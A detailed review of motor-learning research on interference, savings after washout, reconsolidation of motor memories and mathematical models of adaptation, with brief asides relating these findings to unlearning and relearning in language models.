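B can interfere even if it is not the opposite perturbation. In *The interference effects of non-rotated versus counter-rotated trials in visuomotor adaptation*, Hinder, Walk and colleagues (2007) had people move a cursor by pushing and twisting with the arm held still. After learning a 30° rotation, one group rested, another practised with no rotation, and a third practised a 60° rotation the other way. Five hours later, people who had rested started the original task better than they had the first time, while those who had practised with no rotation started it like beginners. Hinder and colleagues call this full interference, and note that in force-field experiments, practice without a force had not interfered. However, they compared starting performance, which may have been worse simply because practice with no rotation removed what was left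 of the adaptation.

In *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation*, Avraham and Ivry (2025) tested whether normal practice also weakens later learning, to explain the anti-savings that Avraham and colleagues had found in implicit recalibration. People might respond less to an error they have seen many times, or the washout might interfere with relearning. Across five experiments, 236 people used their own computers to reach for targets with the same 15° clamped feedback as in the earlier study.

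The first experiment repeated the usual procedure with 44 people. They had 80 rounds of clamped feedback, then ten rounds without a cursor to measure the aftereffect. The washout again began with a reversed clamp, followed by at least 70 rounds of truthful feedback. When the original clamp returned, people adapted less than before, and their aftereffect was 3.5° smaller.

In the second experiment, another 44 people had no cursor during the 110 rounds of washout. The weakening disappeared, and the aftereffects differed by only 0.2°. If people had become less responsive to a familiar error, they should have adapted less here too. Many people still had some adaptation left at the end of this washout, which gave them a head start in relearning. But the two learning curves met after about 20 rounds, and even people whose adaptation had fully faded showed no weakening.

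The third experiment tested whether the large opposite errors in the usual washout caused the weakening. For each person, the computer rotated the cursor enough to hide the adaptation. If someone's hand had drifted 19° clockwise, for example, the cursor turned 19° counterclockwise and landed near the target. The rotation then shrank by 1° per round until the cursor showed the hand's actual direction. During this phase, people's errors averaged only 2.9° in the opposite direction, small compared with the normal scatter of their reaches, about 10°. Avraham and Ivry expected this gradual washout to prevent the weakening, but the aftereffect was still 3.1° smaller the second time. People who had experienced larger opposite errors showed no more weakening than the rest.

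That left normal feedback itself as a possible cause. In the fourth experiment, 44 people reached to two pairs of targets on opposite sides of the screen. At one pair, they learned, went through a washout and relearned, as in the first experiment. At the other pair, they had 85 rounds of normal feedback before their first exposure to the clamp there. The resulting aftereffect was 3.5° smaller than the one after initial learning at the first pair, and about the same as the one after relearning.

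Something might still have carried over from one pair of targets to the other. The fifth experiment therefore gave 60 people no clamped feedback until the learning phase, which started at the same time for three pairs of targets. Before that, they had 5 rounds of normal feedback at one pair, 45 at another and 85 at the third. They adapted less at the targets where they had more normal practice. The aftereffect was about 0.04° smaller for each extra round of normal feedback, or roughly 3° smaller at the most practised pair than at the least practised.

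This is anterograde interference, since people had no earlier adaptation that the normal practice could damage. It also seems specific to the practised targets, because everyone in the study had presumably used a mouse or trackpad with normal feedback for years, yet 80 extra rounds at particular targets made a difference.

Avraham and Ivry compare the effect to *latent inhibition* in animal conditioning. An animal that has often heard a tone with no consequence is slower to learn that the tone now predicts a shock. Likewise, people who have often reached to a target with normal feedback may be slower to link that target with a shifted cursor. The comparison does not fit the second experiment well, because many reaches without feedback should also have weakened relearning. Avraham and Ivry suggest that when the cursor disappears right after learning, the motor system carries on as if the situation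 had not changed. They predict that a long period without feedback at the start of an experiment would weaken later learning.

Hamel, Lepage and Bernier (2021) propose a rival explanation in *Anterograde interference emerges along a gradient as a function of task similarity*. They suggest that learning temporarily limits further change in the brain networks it uses, so two tasks interfere when their networks overlap. They had 24 people adapt to a gradually introduced 21° rotation twice, two minutes apart. The aftereffect was smaller the second time, even when both rotations were identical. It shrank less if people had first reached in a different direction, and hardly at all if they had first used the other arm. However, each session included a washout, so interference from normal feedback could also explain the result with identical rotations. Their proposal is harder to reconcile with Avraham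 and Ivry's fifth experiment, in which people adapted less without having adapted to anything before.

### Savings after a washout that is itself training

The standard savings experiment has an A-B-A design in which B is normal reaching, called the washout. The result combines any benefit people keep from first learning A with any interference from the washout. If people relearn A at the same speed as before, they may have kept nothing, or the washout may have cancelled out the benefit they kept.

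The usual comparison between first learning and relearning is also uneven. In Avraham and Ivry's first experiment, people had five rounds of normal feedback before first learning and at least 70 more before relearning. Their fourth experiment allows a fairer comparison, because people had as many rounds with feedback before relearning at one pair of targets as before first learning at the other. The aftereffect was 1.25° larger after relearning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the anti-savings in implicit recalibration may therefore come from the normal practice that precedes relearning, rather than from having learned the task before.

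Normal feedback can also interfere, so the different washouts that Wang and colleagues used for implicit recalibration and implicit aiming are less likely to explain why only implicit aiming showed savings.

Hadjiosif and colleagues suggested that experiments with several targets miss implicit savings because the volatile part of learning fades before people return to the same target. But in Avraham and Ivry's fourth experiment, people returned to a target after about two seconds, which should have preserved nearly all of the volatile learning, and they still adapted less the second time. Avraham and Ivry think the savings Hadjiosif and colleagues measured came from aiming that people had failed to switch off. The experiment does not settle the disagreement, because clamped feedback may exclude a kind of implicit learning that an ordinary rotation allows, as Wang and colleagues argue.

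Removing the cursor is not a neutral washout either. It prevented anti-savings in Avraham and Ivry's experiment, but Kitago and colleagues found that it also abolished savings. A better solution is a control group that goes through the same washout without the first learning. Unlearning in language models is further training and may itself change how fast a model learns, so relearning times should be compared with those of a never-exposed model that went through the same unlearning procedure.

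## Experiments on reconsolidation of motor memories

Krakauer and colleagues found that day-old adaptations resist interference, but this resistance may not be permanent. According to the reconsolidation hypothesis, each recall makes a memory vulnerable again until it restabilises. Interference during that period alters the memory itself, rather than only making it harder to retrieve, as interference does at other times.

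The hypothesis comes from research on animals. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes the experiment that revived it in 2000. Nader and colleagues taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a foot shock. A day later, they played the tone alone, then immediately injected the amygdala, a brain region crucial for fear memories, with a drug that blocks protein production. The next day, these rats showed less fear of the tone. The drug had no such effect on rats that had not heard the tone just before the injection.

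### What a test in people needs

Researchers can't inject such drugs into people's brains, so many try to disrupt the memory with new learning instead. In the usual three-day experiment, people learn task A on the first day. On the second, they perform A briefly and then learn a competing task, B. The experimenter tests A on the third day, after the memory has had time to restabilise.

Poor performance on A at that point doesn't show that recall mattered, because B might have interfered without it. A full test needs four groups: recall followed by B, recall alone, B alone, and neither. The hypothesis predicts that B impairs A more when recall comes first.

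An experiment with pictures shows why the group that only learns B is essential. Van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, had 96 students memorise a set of pictures, assigned them to the four conditions a week later, and tested their recognition the day after that. Accuracy was 76% in the group that did nothing and 73% in the group that only recalled the pictures. It was 64% in the group that recalled them and then learned new ones, and 66% in the group that learned new ones without recalling the old, and the data barely favoured a real difference between these last two groups. Without the group that only learned new pictures, the drop to 64% would have looked like reconsolidation.

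Even a loss that depends on recall may be a retrieval failure, in which the memory is intact but temporarily inaccessible. Performance should then recover under better conditions, so experimenters also need to check whether the loss lasts.

### The finger-tapping experiment and its replications

In the best-known motor test, by Walker and colleagues (2003), people used their left hand to tap a five-digit sequence, such as 4-1-3-2-4, as fast and accurately as they could for 12 periods of 30 seconds, with rests in between. On the second day, 16 people tapped the old sequence for three more periods as a reminder and then learned a new one. By the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence had fallen by about 57%, though their speed had fallen by only 2%. Both measures improved in a group that learned the new sequence without the reminder and in a group that had the reminder but learned no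 new sequence.

Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, tried to reproduce the loss in four experiments with 16 people each. They estimated Walker's effect size as −0.57 from the published graph. This effect size, like those for their own experiments, is the average change divided by the standard deviation.

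| Experiment | Change in accuracy | Effect size for accuracy | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | −57% | −0.57 | −2% |
| Replication with new software | +3.1% | +0.21 | +8.2% |
| Replication with Walker's software | +0.1% | +0.01 | +2.9% |
| Replication stressing speed over accuracy | −2.0% | −0.26 | +5.4% |
| Replication stressing speed, with the hand hidden | −2.6% | −0.27 | +1.1% |

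None of the declines was statistically significant, although the four experiments together had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the size Walker reported. Walker's 57% was also an imprecise estimate, because participants' scores changed by very different amounts. The implied standard deviation was about 100 percentage points, compared with 8 to 15 in the replications.

The replications don't exclude a small loss. Their accuracy data were 5.7 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was a loss, but this ratio fell to 2.1 when Hardwicke and colleagues added an estimate of Walker's result. The evidence was inconclusive for the less accurate half of the participants.

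Their other three experiments, with 48 people, used ten-item sequences that people had to memorise, like a phone number. Thirty-two people recalled the old sequence before learning a new one, and 16 learned the new one without recalling the old. On the third day, the people who had recalled the old sequence reproduced it somewhat better, scoring 0.64 for similarity to the correct sequence, while the others scored 0.49. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

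Walker and Stickgold responded that the replications had included a wider range of ages and testing times. In *Reply to Walker and Stickgold*, Hardwicke and Shanks answered that they had already checked, and neither factor was appreciably related to the results. Walker and Stickgold also cited two studies as independent replications. The researchers in those studies used magnetic stimulation of the brain during recall, and people still improved slightly overnight, though less than a control group, whereas Walker had reported a loss.

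### Brief recall and short delays

De Beukelaar and colleagues found in 2014 that learning a new sequence impaired the old one only if people had recalled the old one for less than a minute. The reminder in Hardwicke's experiments lasted 90 seconds, which might explain why they showed no impairment. But Walker's reminder was just as long, so by that explanation Walker shouldn't have found an impairment either.

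*Reconsolidation of Motor Memories Is a Time-Dependent Process* (de Beukelaar, Woolley and colleagues, 2016) describes a later experiment in which the recall stayed short and the pause after it varied. Four groups of 12 people tapped the old sequence ten times and started learning the new one 0, 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. The researchers combined speed and accuracy into one score. By the next day, the 20-second group had become significantly worse at the old sequence, but the 60-second group had not. Across all four groups, longer pauses went with smaller losses. De Beukelaar and colleagues conclude that the memory restabilises with time, without further practice.

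All four groups recalled the old sequence and learned a new one, so the experiment can't show that recall was necessary. A pause might simply help people keep the two sequences apart. De Beukelaar and colleagues had also shown in an earlier study that people quickly make up the loss with practice, so they analysed only the first trial of the final day.

Brief recall does not always make a motor memory vulnerable to interference. Herszage, Bönstrup and colleagues (2023) found no such effect when they tested brief recall online in the early stages of learning a sequence (*Reactivation-induced motor skill modulation does not operate at a rapid micro-timescale level*).

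### Competition between the old and new sequence

Gabitov, Boutin and colleagues (2017), in *Re-stepping into the same river*, used an equally short reminder and proposed a different explanation. They trained 70 people to tap a sequence. The next day, 55 of them tapped it for about 18 seconds and were faster than at the end of training, taking 8.5 seconds for the last 30 key presses instead of 9.4. People usually show an overnight gain like this as a tapping skill consolidates.

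Twenty of them then learned a new sequence straight away. By the third day they had lost the gain and returned to the speed they had reached at the end of training. People who waited eight hours before learning the new sequence kept the gain, as did people who never learned one. Accuracy did not change. The interference therefore removed one night's improvement but left the rest of the skill intact.

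Their speed recovered over the next few blocks of practice, which might mean that they were retrieving the old memory. To check this, Gabitov and colleagues looked at the rhythm of the key presses. Retrieval should have brought back the old rhythm, but the participants gradually developed a new one. The researchers took this as a sign of real memory loss, but they reject reconsolidation as the cause. They propose that people store the new sequence in connection with the old one, so the two memories compete when people perform either sequence.

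A follow-up, *Susceptibility of consolidated procedural memory to interference* (Gabitov, Boutin and colleagues, 2019), added 15 people who learned the new sequence without first recalling the old one. Their performance of the old sequence suffered similarly. But people performed the new sequence worse on the third day if they had learned it immediately after recalling the old one. Competition can explain both results, whereas the reconsolidation hypothesis doesn't explain why the old sequence suffered without recall.

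The follow-up had no group that neither recalled the old sequence nor learned a new one. In the 2017 experiment, 15 people did nothing on the second day, and they also showed no gain on the third. The people who learned a new sequence without recalling the old one may therefore have done badly because they missed a short practice session. Gabitov and colleagues anticipated this problem and used the tapping rhythm to tell forgetting from a slow start, but the extra group would have been a more direct check. It is also uncertain whether a short practice session helps. In *Does Motor Memory Reactivation through Practice and Post-Learning Sleep Modulate Consolidation?*, people who briefly practised a similar task the morning after learning it did no better on the fifth day than people who hadn't.

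Research on memory for events offers some support for the idea that people integrate new learning with old. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, manipulated people's mood and found that new material altered an older memory only when the mood was the same during learning, recall and the final test. If recall had made the memory changeable and the new material had rewritten it, the change should have appeared whatever people's mood at the test.

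### Adaptation to rotations and force fields

Tapping a sequence means putting familiar finger movements in a new order, so findings about it may not apply to adaptation. Caithness and colleagues (2004) studied adaptation, using both rotations and force fields in the A-B-A design. Sing and Smith report that in this study, practising B completely removed the benefit of having learned A, whether people practised B five minutes or 24 hours after A.

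This result contradicts the view that a day is enough to protect an adaptation. A supporter of reconsolidation could reply that the memory of A had consolidated, but that returning to the same apparatus the next day made people recall it and exposed it to damage from B. Competition explains the result equally well, since B was the more recent habit when people returned to A. To choose between these explanations, experimenters need to compare people who recall A before learning B with people who don't.

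The way people practised A may also matter. *The influence of catch trials on the consolidation of motor memory* (2013) points out that earlier force-field studies that found consolidation used catch trials, in which the force is unexpectedly absent, while Caithness and colleagues did not. Overduin and colleagues had tested this with opposite force fields learned six hours apart. People retained the first field only if their training included catch trials. Some of the disagreement about day-old memories may thus come from differences in training unrelated to recall.

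*Reactivation Protects Human Motor Memories Against Interference from Competing Inputs* (2025) tests directly in adaptation whether recalling a motor memory makes it more vulnerable, as the reconsolidation hypothesis predicts. In a series of three-day experiments, people learned a rotation on the first day, learned its opposite on the second and returned to the original on the third. As the title indicates, recall instead protected the memory of the first rotation against interference from the opposite one.

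### How much the motor evidence can support

FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists only one replication of Walker's paper, *Dissociable stages of human memory consolidation and reconsolidation*. It is the one by Hardwicke and colleagues, and FORRT records it as failed. No registered replication or meta-analysis of the motor experiments seems to have appeared since 2024.

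The difficulties extend to research on fear, where experimenters can give people a drug instead of a competing task. A laboratory in Amsterdam had reported that propranolol weakened a fear memory if people experienced exactly one surprise during recall, but not if they experienced none or several. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues repeated the experiment in the same laboratory with 91 people and a preregistered plan, and found no such effect (*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, 2022). Their result is hard to interpret, though, because the comparison groups hadn't retained the expected fear response either.

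Supporters of the hypothesis can attribute a failed replication to recall that was too long or to the wrong amount of surprise. These conditions may be real, and animal studies support some of them. But supporters need to predict new results with them before using them to explain failed replications, and the conditions must also fit the original finding. Walker's participants practised the whole sequence again, which should have involved little surprise.

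The tapping experiments suggest that learning a new sequence soon after performing an old one can make people temporarily lose some of their recent improvement. They give little reason to think that recall opens the old memory to rewriting, and the 2025 experiments on rotations suggest that recall may make the memory harder to rewrite. The motor evidence therefore can't support a proposal to make unlearning more thorough by first prompting a language model to use the unwanted capability, and the proposal would need to be tested in models.

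## Mathematical models of motor memory

When people learn a perturbation and then its opposite, their reaches are briefly normal during the switch. At that point they may have forgotten the first perturbation, or they may hold two memories that cancel out. Researchers can't tell which from the reach alone, because it is straight in both cases. They use mathematical models to express each possibility as equations, predict what people will do next, and test those predictions.

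### A fast part and a slow part

The simplest model treats adaptation as a single quantity. After each movement, the learner keeps most of it and adds a fraction of the latest error. This reproduces an ordinary learning curve, but it can't produce savings, because once the quantity is back at zero, the learner is in the same state as a beginner.

Smith and colleagues split the quantity in two. The output $x$ on trial $n$, which is how much of the perturbation the person cancels, is the sum of a fast part and a slow part:

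$$x(n) = x_f(n) + x_s(n)$$

The error is $e(n) = p(n) - x(n)$, where $p$ is 1 for the perturbation, −1 for its opposite and 0 for normal reaching. After each trial both parts change by the same rule:

$$x_f(n+1) = A_f\,x_f(n) + B_f\,e(n)$$

$$x_s(n+1) = A_s\,x_s(n) + B_s\,e(n)$$

$A$ is the retention, the fraction of a part's value that carries over from one trial to the next, and $B$ is the learning rate. Smith and colleagues fitted the model to the average force-field data of their 14 participants and obtained $A_f = 0.59$ and $B_f = 0.21$ for the fast part, and $A_s = 0.992$ and $B_s = 0.02$ for the slow part. On each trial, the fast part therefore loses 41% of its value and adds about a fifth of the error, while the slow part loses less than 1% and adds 2% of the error. The retention estimate is precise for the slow part (0.990 to 0.994) but much less so for the fast part (0.43 to 0.76).

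### A worked example of spontaneous recovery

Suppose someone trains until neither part changes any more. Each part then gains as much per trial as it loses, so $x_f = 0.21e/0.41$, or $0.51e$, and $x_s = 0.02e/0.008$, or $2.5e$. The output $x$ is their sum, $3.01e$. Since $e = 1 - x$, the remaining error is 0.25 and the output is 0.75. The slow part contributes 0.62 of that output and the fast part 0.13.

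The perturbation then reverses. The first error is −1 − 0.75 = −1.75, which takes the fast part to 0.59 × 0.13 − 0.21 × 1.75 = −0.29. The slow part barely changes. After four reversed trials, the experimenter holds the error at zero, so both parts only decay. The table gives rounded values.

| Stage | Fast part | Slow part | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adaptation | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| After 1 opposite trial | −0.29 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
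| After 2 opposite trials | −0.44 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| After 4 opposite trials | −0.51 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| After 1 error-free trial | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After 5 error-free trials | −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

After four opposite trials, the output is almost exactly zero because the fast part cancels the slow part, which still has four-fifths of its earlier value. Once errors stop, the fast part decays within a few trials and the first adaptation reappears. The output peaks at 0.46 and then fades by a little under 1% per trial. This is called spontaneous recovery, and Smith and colleagues saw the same quick rise and slow decline in people. Their participants had 15 opposite trials, which in the same equations reduces the slow part to 0.27 and the rebound to about 0.24.

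The rebound also counted against a competing model. Kojima and colleagues had found savings in monkeys' eye movements and explained them with two processes, one that increases the size of a movement and one that decreases it. That model also produces savings, but in its basic form the output stays at zero when errors stop. If the two processes differ in retention, the model can produce a rebound, but always in the same direction. In the force-field experiment, half the participants learned the clockwise field first and half the counterclockwise one, and each group rebounded towards the field it had learned first.

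It is less clear what the two parts correspond to. *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation* considers the possibility that a fast, deliberate strategy cancels a slow, implicit adaptation. If so, telling people to stop aiming should reveal the adaptation. Behaviour alone also can't determine how the parts connect. Smith and colleagues show that a system in which both parts respond directly to the error can produce the same output as one in which only the fast part does and then trains the slow part. They add that the two parts need not be separate brain systems, since a single synapse might change on several timescales.

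In the equations, motor memory changes from trial to trial, regardless of the time between trials. Smith and colleagues chose this because earlier studies had found little forgetting over up to an hour without movement. However, the better-fitting models in a later paper, *Between-Trial Forgetting Due to Interference and Time in Motor Adaptation*, include forgetting over time, with time constants of about one minute for the fast part and 20 minutes for the slow part. A short pause could therefore reveal the slow part, as error-free trials do. This is consistent with the hidden adaptation that Hadjiosif and colleagues found when people paused for a minute after washout.

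### Savings and interference from the same equations

If the original perturbation returns after the four opposite trials, the output climbs to 0.69 in five trials, compared with only 0.39 for a beginner. The learning rates are the same, but the slow part has already adapted to the perturbation, and the fast part's opposing output disappears quickly.

If the opposite perturbation continues instead, the same leftover adaptation slows learning. Five more trials bring the output to only −0.09, whereas a beginner would have reached −0.39. So one hidden quantity produces both savings and anterograde interference, depending on the direction of the perturbation.

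Sing and Smith tested the model's interference prediction using parameters from the earlier spontaneous-recovery data, without fitting any to their own. For the four groups with the longest training, the model predicted a 54% reduction in learning, almost exactly what participants showed. Across all training lengths, it accounted for 91% of the variation.

The model did worse with the group that trained in a field of half the strength, predicting a 33% reduction when people showed 62%. Sing and Smith suggest that the slow part responds disproportionately well to small errors, which a fixed learning rate can't capture. People who had trained for different lengths of time also still differed more late in the opposite field than the model predicted, possibly because some processes are slower than the slow part.

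The equations also predict how fast an adaptation can be undone. After ten trials of training, most of the output comes from the fast part, and a single normal reach removes 52% of the output, compared with 31% after full adaptation. Brief training should therefore wash out faster than it was learned, and longer training should remove that asymmetry.

### Savings after the memory should be empty

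With the published values, normal reaches after training lower the output towards zero without crossing it. Unlike opposite training, this plain washout brings the output to zero only as the fast and slow parts both approach zero. After 200 normal reaches, the slow part has fallen from 0.62 to about 0.01, which leaves almost nothing to speed up relearning.

Zarahn, Weston and colleagues (2008), in *Explaining Savings for Visuomotor Adaptation*, turned this into a general objection. The two-process equations are linear and their parameters never change, so the responses to successive perturbations simply add up. On trial $k$ of relearning,

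$$x_{\text{relearning}}(k) = x_{\text{first}}(k) + r(k)$$

where $x_{\text{first}}$ is the original learning curve and $r$ is whatever would have remained of the earlier training if the perturbation had stayed off. A long washout takes $r$ to zero, and relearning must then repeat the first learning exactly. Adding a third or a tenth process makes no difference, as long as the system stays linear, its parameters stay fixed and every part eventually empties. Smith and colleagues had seen the same thing in their own simulations, where savings shrank as they inserted more normal trials. They counted this in the model's favour, because Kojima's monkeys had lost their savings in the same way.

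People don't always lose their savings after returning to normal movements. Zarahn and colleagues had six people learn a 30° rotation, make eight movements with the opposite rotation and then relearn the first. Another eight people learned a 45° rotation, made 40 movements without a rotation (washout) and then relearned it. Both groups relearned faster than they had first learned, by about the same amount. The two-process model, fitted to each person, explained 65% of the savings after opposite training but only 1.5% after washout. A version whose retention and learning rates could change between phases explained over 85% of the savings in both groups. It also fitted the data better after a penalty for its extra parameters, though not significantly.

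A washout of forty movements is short and probably left some hidden adaptation, but Hadjiosif and colleagues found savings even after 800 movements, so the objection still holds. The 45° rotation may also have prompted people to recall an aiming strategy, which would appear as a higher learning rate in a fitted curve.

A model with new parameters for each phase describes savings but doesn't explain them, because it has no rule for how the first learning changes the parameters. Two later models supply such a rule. In the first, people become more sensitive to errors they have met before. In the second, they keep separate memories and work out which one applies.

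*Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances* proposed part of the second idea earlier. In its model, the learner divides each error between the body and the outside world. Whatever it attributes to the world doesn't have to be unlearned when the disturbance disappears, so washout can't erase it.

### Sensitivity to familiar errors

Herzfeld, Vaswani and colleagues (2014), in *A Memory of Errors in Sensorimotor Learning*, start from the single-quantity model and let its learning rate $\eta$ depend on the error:

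$$x(n+1) = a\,x(n) + \eta(e(n))\,e(n)$$

$$\eta(e) = \sum_i w_i\, g_i(e), \qquad g_i(e) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(e-c_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $g_i$ is a bump centred on one particular error $c_i$, and its weight $w_i$ sets how much people learn from errors close to that one. After every trial the weights change:

$$w(n+1) = w(n) + \beta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(e(n-1)\,e(n)\big)\,\frac{g(e(n-1))}{g(e(n-1))^{T} g(e(n-1))}$$

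Here $w$ and $g$ are the full lists of weights and bumps, and $\beta$ sets the size of the change. Sensitivity to errors like the first goes up if the next error points the same way, because the person corrected too little, and goes down if the next error points the other way. Herzfeld and colleagues compare the rule to RPROP, a machine learning method for adjusting learning rates, but their rule adjusts sensitivity only for errors of a particular size and direction.

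In the first experiments, which tested the rule itself, people learned more from the same push when the perturbation usually persisted from trial to trial, and less when it kept switching. In a further experiment, 16 people pressed against a sensor to produce a target force. Rapidly alternating 8-newton perturbations reduced how much they learned from an 8-newton error. A slowly switching 4-newton perturbation then raised how much they learned from a −4-newton error, though nobody had applied a −4-newton perturbation and the error had occurred only when the 4-newton perturbation stopped. Both changes were present at once, so people had not just become more or less sensitive to errors in general.

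The savings experiment had ten people per group, all tested on a 30° rotation after a washout. People who had previously learned the same rotation through a sudden onset relearned it faster. People who had learned it through a gradual onset, and so had never made large errors, did not. The most informative group had learned the opposite rotation, which then stopped suddenly, causing the same errors as the onset of the test rotation. These people learned the test rotation faster than beginners, although they had never experienced it. The benefit disappeared when a pause or a gradual washout made those errors smaller.

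Leow and colleagues separated errors from actions more directly by independently varying whether people had previously experienced the relevant errors and whether they had repeated the movement that would correct them. Experiencing the errors was necessary and sufficient for savings, while repeating the movement was neither.

These results make it hard to argue that savings come only from remembering successful movements. But people may have learned faster because they started using an aiming strategy sooner, since a large, familiar error is a good reminder of a strategy. Implicit recalibration usually shows anti-savings, the opposite of what growing sensitivity to error would produce. *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation* also reports that recent errors had no influence on implicit sensitivity. If sensitivity does grow, it may do so mainly in the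 strategic part of learning.

Error-free washout is another difficulty for this rule, which changes the weights only when there are errors. Sensitivity, and therefore savings, should survive a long run of reaches that look perfect, but neither did in Kitago's small error-clamp group.

The model also can't fully account for interference by itself, because it has no slow part to hold back the learning of an opposite perturbation. Herzfeld and colleagues suspect that the memory of errors changes the fast part of a two-process system, and a model combining the two would keep the slow part's interference. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* notes that researchers have modelled savings with several rates, with a changing rate and with both together.

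### Separate memories and the context that applies

Someone who picks up a full cup and then an empty one does not unlearn the first weight to lift the second. *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021) models this kind of switching. In its model, COIN, the learner keeps a separate memory for each *context*, a situation with its own dynamics, and has to infer which context it is in. According to *Structuring the World*, the learner has to infer this because people rarely have reliable information about whether the context has changed or a new one has appeared.

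On each trial the calculation runs in four steps. Before the movement, it gives every known context a probability, based on how contexts have followed one another and on any cue, such as the look of the cup. A small share goes to a context not yet met. The output is then the average of the memories, each weighted by the probability of its context:

$$u = \sum_j P(j \mid \text{cue, past})\;\hat{x}_j$$

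where $\hat{x}_j$ is the correction stored for context $j$. Once the movement has produced feedback, Bayes' rule revises the probabilities:

$$r_j \propto P(j \mid \text{cue, past}) \times P(\text{feedback} \mid j)$$

Finally, each memory changes in proportion to its revised probability $r_j$. If no known context explains the feedback well, the learner creates a new memory.

Output can therefore change in two ways. Heald and colleagues call a change in the memories *proper learning* and a change in the probabilities alone *apparent learning*. Suppose the stored corrections are 0 for normal reaching, 1 for the first perturbation and −1 for its opposite. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the output is zero. If the probabilities shift to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the output rises to 0.5 although no memory has changed. COIN explains spontaneous recovery as apparent learning. The first perturbation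 occurred on most trials, so the learner soon expects it again once the opposite one stops.

COIN explains savings in a similar way. A sudden washout mostly updates the memory for normal reaching and leaves the memory of the perturbation largely intact, so relearning mostly requires recognising the old context. A gradual perturbation never prompts the learner to create a new memory, so there is less to recall later. COIN therefore has its own explanation of why Herzfeld's gradual group showed no savings. It explains less clearly why learning one rotation should speed up learning the opposite one, since people have no memory of a rotation they have never experienced.

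Heald and colleagues designed an experiment for which COIN and the two-process model make different predictions. Eight people completed the usual spontaneous-recovery session, except that two trials with the original perturbation replaced the third and fourth error-free trials. In the worked example of the two-process model above, these two reminders raise the output by 0.20 over ordinary spontaneous recovery, but almost all of the increase is in the fast process, and only 0.03 remains five trials later. In COIN, the reminders are strong evidence that the old context is back, so the output should stay high and decline only as the memory decays. The participants' recovery was strong and lasted until the end of the experiment. COIN fitted the data better than the two-process model for six of the eight, and for six of another eight who had no reminders, even after a penalty for having seven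 parameters instead of five.

Another experiment tested whether several memories change at once in 24 people. Participants first learned to associate each of two targets with its own force field. Then the experimenters sometimes paired a target with the wrong field. The memory for the first target changed most when both the target and the field matched it, least when neither did, and by an intermediate amount when only one did. A learner that updated all memories equally would not show this gradation, and one that updated a single memory per trial would show it on average only if it sometimes picked the wrong memory.

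*Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* describes a simpler way to add contexts, using one fast part that every context shares and a separate slow part for each. This model can hold two opposite force fields at once, but it needs a clear cue to choose between the slow parts. COIN can infer the context from errors alone, but it is more complicated, and a change in its behaviour can come about in many ways. Its good fits to 16 people don't show that the brain performs the calculation. Savings alone are also weak evidence for COIN, because simulated reaching networks can show them without any contextual input.

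### Estimating the disturbance

The newest of these models comes from control engineering. According to the *internal model principle*, a controller can fully remove a lasting disturbance only if it contains a model of that kind of disturbance. Sharma, ’t Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*, apply this to rotated cursors. Their *disturbance observer* subtracts the effect of the person's own motor command from the visual error, and what remains is the rotation. For a constant perturbation $p$, the core of the model reduces to

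$$\hat{w}(n+1) = F\,\hat{w}(n) + (1-F)\,p$$

$$x(n+1) = K\,e(n) + \psi\,\hat{w}(n)$$

The estimate $\hat{w}$ moves towards the perturbation at a speed set by $F$, which is usually between 0.7 and 0.9. $K$, about 0.25, scales the immediate reaction to the last error, and $\psi$ sets how much of the perturbation the person eventually cancels. Sharma and colleagues show that this core is a variant of the two-process model, with the error as its fast state and the estimate as its slow one, and it produces spontaneous recovery for the same reason. With $F = 0.9$ and $\psi = 1$, five trials with the opposite perturbation after full learning leave the estimate at 0.18 and the output slightly below zero. When normal reaching resumes, the output rebounds to about 0.18.

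The full model adds a *feedforward system*, which guides the hand when there is no cursor or when people are told to ignore it. The system learns from the observer during ordinary practice, but this learning stays hidden until the task changes and the system takes control. In an earlier experiment, rotations from 15° to 90° all left aftereffects of similar size. Sharma and colleagues explain this by a switch to the feedforward system, whose response levels off as rotations get larger.

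The model can reproduce savings in four ways: through a leftover estimate after opposite training, through re-aiming, through greater sensitivity to error, and through slow transfer into the feedforward system. But its parameters are constants, so Sharma and colleagues doubled $K$ by hand from the start of washout to simulate greater sensitivity, and set the aim to half the rotation to simulate re-aiming. These mechanisms can produce realistic curves, but the model does not predict when people will use them. Their experiments, with 80 people, tested how adaptation levels off when the cursor only partly follows the hand, so they add no new evidence on savings.

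### What each model predicts

The models explain savings differently, which matters for fine-tuned networks. If savings are a remnant of the earlier learning, as in the two-process model, more washout should remove them. If they come from increased sensitivity to certain errors, nothing of the old behaviour needs to remain, because each further trial has a larger effect. If the old memory is intact but inactive, even a very long washout may mostly train something else, and the right cue could bring the behaviour back without relearning.

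The predictions below are for a perturbation that starts and stops suddenly. "Opposite training" lasts just long enough to bring the output to zero.

| Model | Short washout | Long washout | Opposite training | Change of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-process model | Relearning starts ahead, because some adaptation remains | No savings | Savings for the first perturbation, slower learning of the opposite one, spontaneous recovery | No effect, since every situation shares the same two parts |
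| Growing error sensitivity | Savings if the same errors return | Savings persist | Savings if the same errors return; no interference or spontaneous recovery unless a slow part is added | Savings carry over wherever the same errors occur |
| Contextual inference (COIN) | Savings through return to the old memory | Savings persist but weaken as the memory decays | Savings, slower learning of the opposite perturbation, spontaneous recovery | A cue or a few familiar errors can bring back the old adaptation |
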